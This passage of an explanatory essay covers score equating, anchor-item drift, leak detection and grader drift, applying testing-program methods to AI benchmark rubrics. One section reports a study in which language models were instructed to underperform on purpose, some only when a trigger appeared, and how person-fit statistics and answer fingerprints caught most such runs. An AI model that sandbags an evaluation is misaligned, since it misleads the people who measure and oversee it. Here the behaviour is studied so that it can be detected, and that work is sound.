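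Prediction multiplies the second term by the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.8, the predicted old score for a new score of 14 is 16.4. Predicting the new score from an old score of 16.4 then gives about 12.6 rather than 14, because each prediction moves the score towards the average. Prediction therefore fails the symmetry requirement, and a team that used it to convert scores would understate how far the best systems are from the rest.

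Equipercentile equating allows the relationship between the scores to curve. It has three main steps:

1. For each score on the new version, find the percentage of test-takers at or below it.
2. Find the score on the old version with the same percentage at or below it.
3. Pair the two scores, interpolating where the match falls between whole numbers.

If 80% of systems score 13 or less on the new rubric and 80% score 17 or less on the old one, a new score of 13 converts to an old score of 17. Analysts usually smooth the results because percentages from a limited sample are uneven. With only 12 systems, each one accounts for more than 8 percentage points, so there would be little data to smooth.

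When the groups differ in ability, these methods need the common items to link the two versions. One approach uses the group that took the new version to convert new scores to scores on the common items, then uses the other group to convert those to old scores. Another uses the common items to estimate how a combined group would have scored on each version. In the studies Moses reviews, the first approach tends to be less biased when the groups differ a lot, so it seems the better choice for comparing a new generation of AI systems with a much weaker one.

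The arithmetic produces a conversion table for any two columns of numbers, even random ones. Moses cites a rule that a concordance needs a correlation of at least 0.866 between the two sets of scores, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other.

### Item response methods, with a worked example

Item response methods put items and test-takers on one ability scale before converting total scores. The zero of that scale is arbitrary, and many programs set it to the average ability of the group that supplied the data, so the same item gets a different difficulty when a stronger group takes it.

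Suppose an old rubric and a new one share three criteria. A team estimates their difficulties from last year's systems, then again from this year's stronger ones:

| Common criterion | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty when recalibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The criteria look easier only because the zero point is now the average of a stronger group. To return to the old scale, the team adds 1 to every difficulty and every ability from the new calibration. A system's ability of 0.5 on the new calibration becomes 1.5 on the old scale, and a new criterion's difficulty of 2 becomes 3.

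With a discrimination of 1, the system's chance of meeting the third criterion is 62% on either scale. If the team used the old difficulty without shifting the ability, it would predict only 38%.

In this example, all three criteria moved by the same amount. In real data, they will move by somewhat different amounts, and the spread of the difficulties may change as well. The two-parameter model then needs a multiplier, A, as well as a shift, B:

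difficulty on old scale = A × (new difficulty) + B

A is the standard deviation of the common items' old difficulties divided by the standard deviation of their new difficulties. B is the mean of the old difficulties minus A times the mean of the new ones. The same formula converts abilities, and discriminations are divided by A. In the example, A is 1 and B is 1.

A team that reports total scores rather than abilities needs one more step. For any given ability, adding up the chances of success on every item gives the expected total on each version, and the two totals are treated as equivalent. In an example from Cook and Eignor, a score of 45 on a new test corresponds to an ability of about 1.59, which gives a score of 43.27 on the old test because the old test is slightly harder. Strictly, this conversion applies to expected scores, while real scores include chance. Cook and Eignor say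 that using it for real scores has no theoretical justification but gives reasonable results.

These models need a lot of data. When Cook and Eignor wrote, the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 test-takers per item for a three-parameter model. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, tested 69 equating methods with fewer test-takers. They split each of 1,000 real exams into two overlapping versions, gave each method the results of separate groups of test-takers, and compared the resulting score conversions with one based on all the test-takers.

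With up to 100 candidates per version, a Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, was one of the best methods. More complex models did best when there were 500 or more candidates and the groups clearly differed in ability. Many methods gave similar results, but leaving the scores unadjusted was consistently worse than at least one alternative.

The study supports using simple models for AI evaluations, but it doesn't show that they will work there. Its smallest groups had 50 candidates, and many leaderboards have fewer than 50 systems. Both versions came from the same exam, so they were much more alike than an old rubric and a deliberately harder one would be.

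Errors can also build up when each version is linked only to the one before it. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones, which made a bad link easier to detect and less damaging.

### Resetting the scale: the SAT in 1995

Equating keeps the meaning of a reported score fixed while the questions change. In April 1995, the College Board, which runs the SAT, instead changed what the reported scores meant without changing the difficulty of the test.

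For half a century, equating had tied SAT scores to about 10,000 students who took the test in 1941 and whose average defined a score of 500. More than a million students in the class of 1990 took the test, and their averages on the old scale were 422 in verbal and 475 in math. The College Board made this class the new reference group and moved both averages to 500, a change it called recentering.

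One reason was that people misread the scores. According to the College Board, many families thought any score below 500 was below average (Diegmueller, 1994, *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century*). They also thought that scoring 450 in both sections showed equal skill, when 450 was above average in verbal and below average in math.

Equating often put a perfect verbal paper at 760 to 780, but the College Board awarded it 800 anyway. Leaving out one of the 85 questions could therefore lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points.

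The conversion preserved the order of students' scores, apart from ties created or broken by rounding. Dorans gives these equivalents for the 1990 group:

| Share of students at or above the score | Verbal, old | Verbal, new | Math, old | Math, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 360 | 310 | 360 |
| 75% | 340 | 420 | 380 | 430 |
| 50% | 420 | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| 25% | 500 | 570 | 560 | 570 |
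| 10% | 570 | 640 | 650 | 640 |
| 1% | 690 | 760 | 750 | 750 |

Most verbal scores rose by 70 or 80 points. Math scores rose most between 350 and 400, and some high ones fell slightly.

Critics saw this as inflation. Cizek (1994), in *S.A.T. 'Recentering'*, compared it to scratching new lines on a thermometer so that people with a fever appear healthy. Cizek argued that 500 still clearly meant the average performance of applicants when the scale was set, and that the country was losing one of its few long-term measures of educational progress. The testing watchdog FairTest called the change cosmetic and said it did nothing about bias in the questions. Education Week (1996) reported that the dispute was still going on.

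The College Board largely avoided the feared loss of the trend by publishing conversion tables, which let it restate older results on the new scale. College Board (2001) gives averages of 500 and 501 for 1990, compared with 506 and 514 for 2001. Averages needed their own tables because the conversion for individual scores is curved and doesn't work on an average.

A better objection is that the new scale reused the old numbers. Some measurement specialists wanted different ones, but the College Board kept the familiar range of 200 to 800, so a 500 from 1994 and a 500 from 1996 looked the same but meant different things. Dorans, who worked on the change, calls keeping the range a necessary compromise. The College Board marked the new scores with an R until 2001.

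A team that resets the scale of an AI evaluation can avoid this confusion by giving the new scale a different name or range and publishing the conversion. But resetting the scale does not fix saturation, because three systems that all score 20 out of 20 will also have identical scores on the new scale.

### A harder replacement for a saturated rubric

To see which requirements a harder replacement meets, suppose an old rubric has 20 criteria of difficulty 0 and its replacement has 20 of difficulty 3. All 40 criteria have a discrimination of 1, and common items have already put them on the same scale.

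| Ability | Expected score, old rubric | Expected score, new rubric | Standard error of ability, old | Standard error of ability, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 1.68 | 0.50 |

The two rubrics don't meet the equal-reliability requirement because the team designed the new one to be more reliable. In a group split evenly between abilities 3 and 4, real differences account for about 12% of the variation in scores on the old rubric and 54% on the new one. Making the reliabilities equal would undo that improvement. In the same group, chance alone would limit the correlation between the two sets of scores to about 0.26, far below the 0.866 suggested for a concordance.

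Equity fails at the top for the same reason. Matching expected scores converts an old 18 to a new 6.2 and an old 19 to a new 9.7. An old 20 has no match, because no finite ability has an expected score of 20. If the team pairs the two maximum scores, as equipercentile equating does, going from 19 to 20 on the old rubric raises the converted score by over 10 points.

A system at ability 3 gets a perfect score on the old rubric 38% of the time, and that score converts to 20 on the new one. If the system is scored directly on the new rubric, it averages 10 and has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 20, so its developer would not be indifferent between the two rubrics.

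Converting new scores to the old scale avoids the jump but loses the wider separation between systems that the new rubric provides. New scores of 10 and 15, for example, become 19.1 and 19.7. Conversion also shrinks the spread caused by chance. For a system at ability 4, old-rubric scores and converted scores have nearly the same average, but the standard deviation is about 0.6 points for the old-rubric scores and 0.2 for the converted ones.

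Whether a conversion stays the same across groups of systems, a property called population invariance, depends on the method. The new rubric is 10.6 points harder on average for systems at abilities 0 and 1, but only 7.0 points harder for those at 3 and 4, so a conversion that adds the average difference would change with the choice of systems. A conversion based on an item response model would not change, provided the model fits. But strong systems rarely fail the old rubric's criteria, so their scores on it give little evidence of whether the model fits at high abilities.

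The other two requirements, symmetry and an unchanged construct, are easier to meet. A team can ensure symmetry, at least below the maximum score, by choosing a suitable method. Whether the construct stays the same depends on what makes the new criteria hard. Larger workbooks might test more of the same skill, but giving credit for questioning the client's assumptions would add a different skill.

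"Equating" is therefore the wrong word for this kind of replacement. Lord concluded the same about tests in general: strictly speaking, "observed scores on tests of different difficulty cannot be equated". Cook and Eignor are less strict about small differences, which testing programs routinely adjust for, but they say no equating procedure works adequately when tests differ markedly in difficulty, reliability or content.

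Vertical scaling describes this case better, since it links tests of a similar construct that differ in difficulty and in who takes them. It lets the team place old and new systems on one ability scale, with a standard error for each, without claiming that a 19 on one rubric is interchangeable with a 10 on the other. A system with a perfect score on the old rubric would get only a lower bound on its ability.

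The term "equating" still fits routine maintenance. If two of the 20 criteria leak and the team replaces them with two of about the same difficulty, without changing the judge or the task, all the requirements for equating can hold closely enough to plot the old and new totals on the same chart.

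## Anchor items and the detection of drift

If two of a rubric's 20 criteria leak and the team replaces them, the 18 unchanged criteria, called anchors, link the old version to the new one. The link works only if each anchor is as hard as it was before for a system of the same ability. Testing programs therefore choose anchors carefully and recheck them at every use.

### Choosing the anchors

Moses traces the usual rule of thumb, that an anchor set should have at least 20 items or 20% of the items on the test, to Angoff in 1971. With fewer anchors, chance and any single faulty anchor have more influence on the link. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias in the score conversions tended to grow as the anchor set got shorter.

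For a 20-criterion rubric, the rule could mean all the criteria or only four, so it makes more sense to apply it to a whole benchmark. In GDP.xlsx, 20% would be about 158 criteria. Because verdicts within a task overlap, a team would do better to count tasks instead of criteria and keep 14 of the 70 tasks unchanged, each with its full rubric.

Anchors should also cover the same mix of content as the whole test. Suppose half of a benchmark's criteria test finding figures and half test explaining them, but every anchor tests finding figures. If new systems have improved only at finding figures, their anchor scores will make it look as if they have improved at everything. The team will then conclude that its new explanation criteria are unusually hard and raise the scores to compensate.

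The anchors' average difficulty should also match the test's, but the spread of difficulty matters less. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that anchor sets with a narrower spread than the full test seemed to perform as well as miniature versions of it.

Moving an item within a test can make it easier, even if its wording is unchanged. In 2006, 75% of Florida's third-graders reached the proficient level in reading, up from 67% the year before. Earlier gains had been one to three points a year, and in 2007 the figure fell to 69%. An outside review commissioned by the state, the *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test* by Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), found that the 2006 anchors appeared an average of 19.4 places earlier in the test than at their previous use, compared with 4.6 places earlier in 2007. The further an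 item moved toward the start, the more children tended to answer it correctly (correlation −0.58). The equating treated the improved results on these anchors as better reading, which raised the scores.

Geisinger and colleagues considered this by far the most likely explanation, although they expected some of the gain to be real. They advised against rescoring the 2006 tests because no suitable formula exists to correct for a change of position. A simple table could have revealed the problem before the scores came out. *Using P-Value Statistics to Determine the Believability of Equating Results* (2024) recommends listing each common item's change in position next to its change in the proportion of correct answers, as a first step before accepting a gain.

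Anchors are easier to keep secret when they don't count towards the score. A program can put such "external" anchors in a separate section, publish the scored questions and keep the anchors for later years. Florida adopted this design in 2004. But according to Moses, test-takers who recognize the unscored section may not try as hard on it, so the program has to disguise it.

### Why items drift

Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for test-takers of the same ability. Causes include overexposure and changes in the curriculum (He, 2019). Exposure makes an item easier because some test-takers have seen it or heard about it. Teaching to the test also makes items easier, even without a leak, because teachers drill the types of question they know come up every year. Outdated content can make an item harder. If a criterion requires last year's tax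 rate, newer systems may fail it by giving the current one. A change of context, as in Florida, can make an item easier or harder.

An item can drift without being faulty. If schools start to teach division a year earlier, division questions will become easier relative to the others because children have learned more division. Dropping those questions from the anchor set would hide part of a real gain. The same problem would arise if AI developers began training heavily on spreadsheets. Statistics can show that an item has moved relative to the other anchors, but someone has to read the item and find out what changed to decide whether the movement is an error.

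### A leaked anchor

In the three-criterion example of equating, the team added 1 to every recalibrated value to return to the old scale. Now suppose that the third criterion has leaked, so this year's systems find it very easy and it calibrates at −3 instead of 0:

| Common criterion | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty when recalibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −2 | +1 |
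| Second | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Third (leaked) | 1 | −3 | +4 |
| Average | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The average shift is now +2. A system with an ability of 0.5 on the new calibration gets 2.5 on the old scale instead of 1.5, so the leak overstates its ability by one unit. This year's results won't look odd on their own, because the error moves every new ability and difficulty by the same amount. It affects only comparisons with last year, where a new system that is no better than an old one will appear to be one unit ahead. The two-parameter model's multiplier, A, doesn't reveal the error either, because the recalibrated difficulties happen to have the same spread as the old ones, so A is still 1.

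The separate differences do show the problem. Without drift they should all be about equal, but the third criterion's difference is 4 and the other two are 1. If the team drops the third criterion from the link, the shift returns to +1.

This check depends on most anchors being sound. If the second criterion had leaked just as badly, the differences would be 1, 4 and 4, and the only sound criterion would look like the outlier. Dropping it would give a shift of +4, which is further from the truth than the +3 from averaging all three. If all three had leaked equally, the anchors would all give the same wrong shift of +4. The zero of the ability scale is arbitrary, so an equal drop in every anchor's difficulty produces the same data as an equal rise in every system's ability, and no calculation based on the anchors alone can distinguish the two.

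### Methods of detection

The delta plot is the simplest method because it needs only p, the proportion of test-takers who pass each item. The analyst converts each proportion to a difficulty value, delta:

delta = 13 − 4 × (the standard normal value with a proportion p below it)

An item that half the group passes has a delta of 13, one that 84% pass has a delta of about 9, and one that 16% pass has a delta of about 17. The analyst plots each anchor's delta for one year against its delta for the other. If the second group is better by the same amount on every anchor, the points lie close to a straight line. An anchor that has drifted lies away from that line. The method can wrongly flag highly discriminating items, because their deltas change more when the group's ability changes.

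Another method, robust z, uses difficulties from an item response model. Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory Models*, apply it to several such models. For each anchor:

robust z = (its difference − the median difference) / (0.74 × the interquartile range of the differences)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, and multiplying it by 0.74 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The analyst flags an anchor if the absolute value of its z exceeds a threshold. In the software that RDocumentation describes, the threshold depends on the accepted false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%.

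The median and interquartile range are useful because a bad anchor barely affects them. Suppose ten anchors have differences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The median is 1.0, and the last anchor has a robust z of about 23, while none of the others exceeds 1.6. An ordinary z, based on the mean and standard deviation, is only 2.8 for the last anchor because that anchor inflates the standard deviation. With three anchors, an ordinary z can't exceed 1.16 however badly one of them has drifted. Robust z is also unreliable with so few anchors. For differences of 1, 1 and 4, the last anchor's robust z is 2.7 or 1.35, depending on how the software calculates quartiles. This is another reason to have at least 20 anchors.

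Robust z can also flag too many sound anchors. When the sound anchors agree closely, the interquartile range is tiny and a trivial difference may exceed the threshold. *Finding Stability* (2022), a report from the testing company ACT, cites one simulation in which the method flagged too many items and another in which its false-alarm rate was 9% to 12%. At that rate, a program with 28 sound anchors would flag about three of them.

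Displacement is a common check in programs that use the Rasch model. The analyst fixes the anchors at their old difficulties, then calculates how far each would move if the new data alone determined it. The limit is often 0.3 or 0.5 units. In the leaked example, the faulty shift of +2 puts the three criteria at 0, 1 and −1 on the old scale, giving displacements of +1, +1 and −2. All three exceed the limit, and the two sound criteria look harder than before. Once the analyst removes the worst criterion and recalculates, the displacements become 0, 0 and −3. Removing anchors one at a time is therefore safer than removing every anchor that exceeds the limit at once.

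The last approach treats each year's systems as a group and checks for differential item functioning, which means that an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The analyst matches systems from the two years by their scores on the other anchors, then compares their success on the item. Suppose that among matched systems, 40% of last year's and 80% of this year's meet a criterion. The odds of success have risen from 0.67 to 4, a ratio of 6. In a Rasch model, the natural logarithm of this ratio is the fall in difficulty, here about 1.8 units. The method can also show whether the drift is larger for strong systems than for weak ones, but it needs enough systems to match at each score level.

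*Finding Stability* describes a 2005 comparison in which four methods for detecting drift flagged different items, and the choice of method noticeably affected students' scores.

### After an item is flagged

When an anchor item is flagged for drift, staff should check whether its wording, position or scoring key has changed and whether it has appeared online. If they find a mistake, they may be able to correct it. Otherwise, they usually drop the item from the link but can keep it in the test as a new item with a new difficulty. A leaked item shouldn't count towards the score either, since it no longer measures the intended skill.

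Dropping anchors can upset the balance of content, so the remaining set needs another check. Choosing which anchors to drop also gives the analyst some control over the result. Removing an anchor that has become easier lowers the new systems' scores on the old scale, and removing one that has become harder raises them. A team that hopes to report progress should set its removal rules before it sees the scores.

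### The NAEP reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American students to track achievement over time. Its 1986 results showed that reading scores had fallen steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but risen slightly among 13-year-olds. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, called the drops "unbelievable" and said everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). NAEP's other tests showed nothing unusual, and neither did the reading tests of state agencies and commercial publishers. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends.

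The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, looked for mistakes. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Staff even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on a testing day had upset the students. The investigators could not rule out the many small changes NAEP had made to the assessment as a cause, but they could not estimate the effects from the existing data.

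A government panel of 15 experts also blamed the design and administration of the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and included more background questions. The gap between weak and strong students had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. The panel also said the 1984 average for 17-year-olds may have been unusually high because more students had dropped out of school. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

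To separate the two explanations, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of students in 1988. Students from the same year should read equally well on average, so any difference between their results on the two versions would have to come from the versions.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to the summary in Rothman (1990), *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large falls in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend. The report recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared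 in two consecutive assessments. Its conclusion, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", became a maxim of the field.

NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) explains how the program now applies this lesson. NAEP presents items that measure change in identical forms with identical timing, and keeps them in fixed blocks because it assumes an item's difficulty holds only in its own context. Where possible, NAEP links assessments through random samples from one population instead of common items. Re-running the same AI systems on two versions of an evaluation has a similar purpose.

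A test that never changes will eventually cover an outdated curriculum. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a fundamental tension between keeping a test stable and keeping it current, and favors frequent small revisions. A rubric team could do the same by replacing a few tasks at a time and running the old and new versions together whenever it makes a larger change.

The conditions of an AI evaluation can change in the same way. A team might keep all its anchor criteria but give the systems twice as many steps to finish a task. Every anchor could then become easier at once, and comparing the anchors with one another would not reveal the change. Conditions set in software are easier to reproduce than those in a classroom if the team records them, but the judge model may change or become unavailable.

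### Anchors that leak together

A school exam leak usually exposes some of the questions to some of the students. When a team publishes an AI benchmark, every item becomes available, and all of them may end up in the training data of any later system. This is close to the case in which the differences are 4, 4 and 4. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found traces of memorized tasks in models from three developers, so comparing one developer's models with another's may not reveal a leak either.

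Keeping some anchors private makes a common leak easier to detect. Suppose a team has 20 published anchors and 20 private ones of similar content and difficulty. If the estimated shift is 2.5 on the published set and 1 on the private set, exposure probably explains the gap. The comparison depends on an accurate record of who has seen each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that the field share such records, including each item's history of use and reports of contamination.

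Private anchors also become exposed, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the tasks to that developer. The team can limit the exposure by running a reserve set once on current systems, to measure each task's difficulty, and then leaving the set unused until a later generation of systems. But the reserve must include tasks hard enough for that generation.

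### Saturated anchors and chains

An anchor that all the new systems pass has no measurable difficulty for them. If 12 systems at ability 4 attempt a criterion of difficulty 0 with a discrimination of 1, each has a 98% chance of success, and the chance that all 12 succeed is 80%. If all 12 do succeed, the estimated difficulty has no lower limit. A leak would also be almost impossible to detect, because it could raise the success rate only from 98% to 100%.

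One remedy is to link the generations in a chain, so that each generation of systems shares anchors with the next and each set of anchors is harder than the last. The table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated shift between an old and a new generation of 12 systems each. The figures assume that every anchor has a discrimination of 1, that verdicts are independent and that the team knows each system's ability on its own generation's scale.

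| Type of link | Generations 4 units apart | Generations 8 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchors at the old systems' level | 0.50 | Usually no estimate |
| 20 anchors halfway between the two generations | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Chain with steps of 2 units and 20 anchors per step | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Across 4 units, a single set of anchors of intermediate difficulty works as well as a chain. Across 8 units, the chain works better because the single set is too hard for the old systems and too easy for the new ones. Either way, the team has to include tasks that most current systems fail. The finding that anchors don't need the full spread of difficulty is of little use here, because it concerns test versions meant for similar test-takers.

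Random errors in the steps of a chain partly cancel out, so four steps only double the standard error of one step. Errors in the same direction add up. If one anchor in 20 leaks at each step and becomes 3 units easier, it adds 0.15 to each shift. After four steps the total error is 0.6, which is more than the chain's standard error of 0.41.

Moses cites a 1975 study which found that the SAT's verbal and math scales both drifted between 1963 and 1973. A later study gave an old SAT form again and compared its new score conversion with the one produced by the chain of equatings. According to other work Moses reviews, drift gets worse when a program tests continuously and equates many new forms using small groups. AI leaderboards, which add a few systems at a time, are in a similar position.

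### Checks on AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply item checks to AI benchmarks, mainly to find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a benchmark by its average score, which treats the results as measuring one ability. If they do, systems that pass one question should be more likely to pass the others and to have a higher total. The method flags questions that violate this pattern, and human experts review them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

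Invalid questions can greatly affect rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, after a revision removed invalid questions. But no single statistic found all the invalid questions in that benchmark.

The method could detect a leak that mainly helps weak systems, because they would then pass a question that stronger ones fail. It would probably miss a leak that helps the newest and strongest systems, because their success would strengthen the question's correlation with the total score and make the question look better. Finding this kind of drift requires comparing systems from before and after the leak, and the small number of systems limits such comparisons. OpenEval, the archive behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has results from 11 to 252 models per dataset,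 whereas an exam board may have thousands of students per question.

Person-fit statistics examine the test-taker instead of the item, by measuring how surprising a pattern of results is for a test-taker of that ability. For example, if four criteria have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, a system of ability 0 is about 400 times as likely to pass only the two easy ones as to pass only the two hard ones, although both patterns score two out of four. The second pattern might mean that the system had seen the hard criteria before or was failing the easy ones on purpose.

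Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether person-fit checks can detect deliberate underperformance. They ran 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, then instructed models to do badly in different ways. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the checks detected 90% of runs in which a model underperformed on certain categories of question and 97% of those in which a trigger set off the underperformance. When a model underperformed evenly on everything, its results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

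Anchors that drift together have the same blind spot, and historical data again helped. Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of the evenly underperforming runs by comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with its earlier record. A comparison of answers to individual questions, which they call a fingerprint, raised detection to 94–97% and could also reveal when a provider had changed a model without changing its name. The models in these tests were following instructions to underperform, and Rivera and colleagues think such models are probably easier to catch than models trained to hide their underperformance. They did not test for leaked questions. They also warn that future models will need new item calibrations, so the checks depend on items that can drift.

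### Item banks that change continuously

Some programs no longer have distinct old and new versions. The Duolingo English Test draws on a bank of items to which software constantly adds new ones, with initial difficulties predicted from their content. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how to keep such a bank on one scale without reanalyzing its whole history at every update. The main steps are:

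1. Estimate the item difficulties and discriminations for each period separately.
2. Make a provisional link between that period and a reference period through the items they share.
3. Remove the tenth of these anchors that fit the link worst and link again, for at most five rounds.
4. Calculate the final link with a method that gives outlying anchors less influence, and repeat it across many plausible sets of item estimates so that the uncertainty carries over into the results.
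5. Combine the periods, giving more weight to the more precise estimates and correcting for prior assumptions that would otherwise count several times.

The method requires the anchor set to be stable only in aggregate, so one item can become slightly easier while another becomes slightly harder. Jewsbury and colleagues applied it to four quarters of real data and compared the results with a single analysis of all the data together. The two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.998. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the combined analysis, but it isn't evidence against a drift shared by most items, because both analyses used the same responses and relied on the same repeated items.

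A similar bank of criteria would suit an AI evaluation that adds and retires tasks every month, but the evaluation would have far less data. Each quarter of the Duolingo data had tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers, so automatically discarding a tenth of the anchors did little harm. An evaluation with 20 anchors and 12 new systems would lose two anchors in the first round, perhaps sound ones, and would have only 12 verdicts on each remaining anchor if every system made one attempt. Repeated attempts would give a better estimate of how those 12 systems perform, but they wouldn't add more systems to the sample.

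## Drift in human and automated graders

The checks on anchor items don't account for changes in the grader, which also affect the verdicts. If a judge model becomes stricter by the same amount on every criterion, all the anchors drift together and the scores fall, as they would if the systems had got worse.

### Severity, central tendency and halo

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes the main errors human graders make. Severity is a tendency to score consistently lower than other graders or experts, and leniency is the opposite. Severity drift is a change in severity or leniency over time. A grader with central tendency gives mostly middling scores. In a halo effect, the grader's general impression of a response influences the scores on criteria that should be separate.

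A single pass/fail criterion has no middle score, so central tendency matters mainly on point scales. Halo effects can occur in either format. If a grader gives a well-written response the benefit of the doubt on all 20 criteria in a rubric, the verdicts carry less information than 20 independent ones.

Agreement between graders doesn't rule out these faults. Two graders who both accept vague answers will agree on those answers, and Eckes warns that graders can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

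### Estimating severity beside ability

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the grader to the item response model. For a pass/fail criterion, with every discrimination set to 1, it reads:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − c)))

As before, θ is the system's ability and b is the criterion's difficulty. The new term, c, is the grader's severity, on the same scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version of the formula to the scores, from 1 to 5, that human and model graders gave to summaries. This version adds a threshold for each step from one score to the next, since moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3.

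Suppose a system has an ability of 2 and a rubric has 20 criteria of difficulty 0. A judge with a severity of 0 gives the system 17.6 points on average, and a judge with a severity of 1 gives it 14.6. The first judge would also give 14.6 to a system with an ability of 1, so an average of 14.6 could mean either a weaker system or a stricter judge.

The model can separate a grader's severity from a system's ability only if the graders have some responses in common. If last year's judge graded only last year's systems and this year's judge grades only this year's, adding 1 to the new judge's severity and to every new system's ability leaves all the predictions unchanged, even if the criteria stay the same. Testing programs therefore have most or all graders score a shared set of responses, and *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large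 set that covers the full range of scores.

The standard model also assumes that all graders are equally consistent and that severity stays fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a person's score can depend on who was graded just before, and a grader can become more or less discriminating during a long session. A team using a judge model can avoid such order effects by grading each response in a fresh session.

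*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the many-facet model to ratings of hate speech, treats poor fit to the model as information about the items, the graders or the construct. For example, if a judge is unusually strict only on criteria about explanations, the team should reread those criteria before adjusting any scores.

### How testing programs monitor graders

Testing programs mix responses that experts have scored into each grader's queue, so that supervisors can spot graders whose scores differ from the experts'. They also use double marking, in which a second grader independently scores some responses. NAEP has double-marked 5% of responses in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones.

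Double marking shows whether this year's graders agree with one another, but not whether they have all become stricter since last year. Trend scoring can detect that shift by having this year's graders rescore a sample of last year's responses and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

Rescoring old responses can suggest drift where there is none if the sample has a different share of passes from the full set. Suppose last year's graders passed 80% of responses on a criterion. Because grading is noisy, on a second reading they would pass 90% of the responses that had passed and 40% of those that had failed, which is again 80% overall. If the program instead rescores 50 passes and 50 failures, graders with the same standard would pass 45 of the first group and 20 of the second. The number of passes would rise from 50 to 65, and the graders would seem to have become more lenient.

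Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found in simulations that the usual paired comparison is unreliable for this reason. They instead propose taking each original score separately and comparing this year's rescores with the second scores that last year's graders gave at the time. In the example, 40% of the old failures pass on rescoring, the same rate as in last year's second scores, so the comparison doesn't indicate drift. The same problem arises when someone replaces one automated scoring engine with another and checks the new one on equal numbers of old passes and failures.

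An item whose graders have drifted should be treated like any other drifting item. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues warn that changes among graders can make human-scored items unsuitable as anchors. Every rubric criterion needs a grader, so the warning applies to all of a rubric's anchors.

Drift can be very small in a well-run program. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes research by three of the company's staff on a school assessment used in several US states. They measured drift across three consecutive rounds of scoring from 2016 to 2018, using expert-scored responses as the fixed standard, and estimated its effect on students' results. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Graders became slightly stricter on short English answers,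 while on essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

That figure is for whole-test results, in which drifts in opposite directions can partly cancel out. A team that reports scores for separate criteria would not benefit from this cancellation.

### Criteria drift

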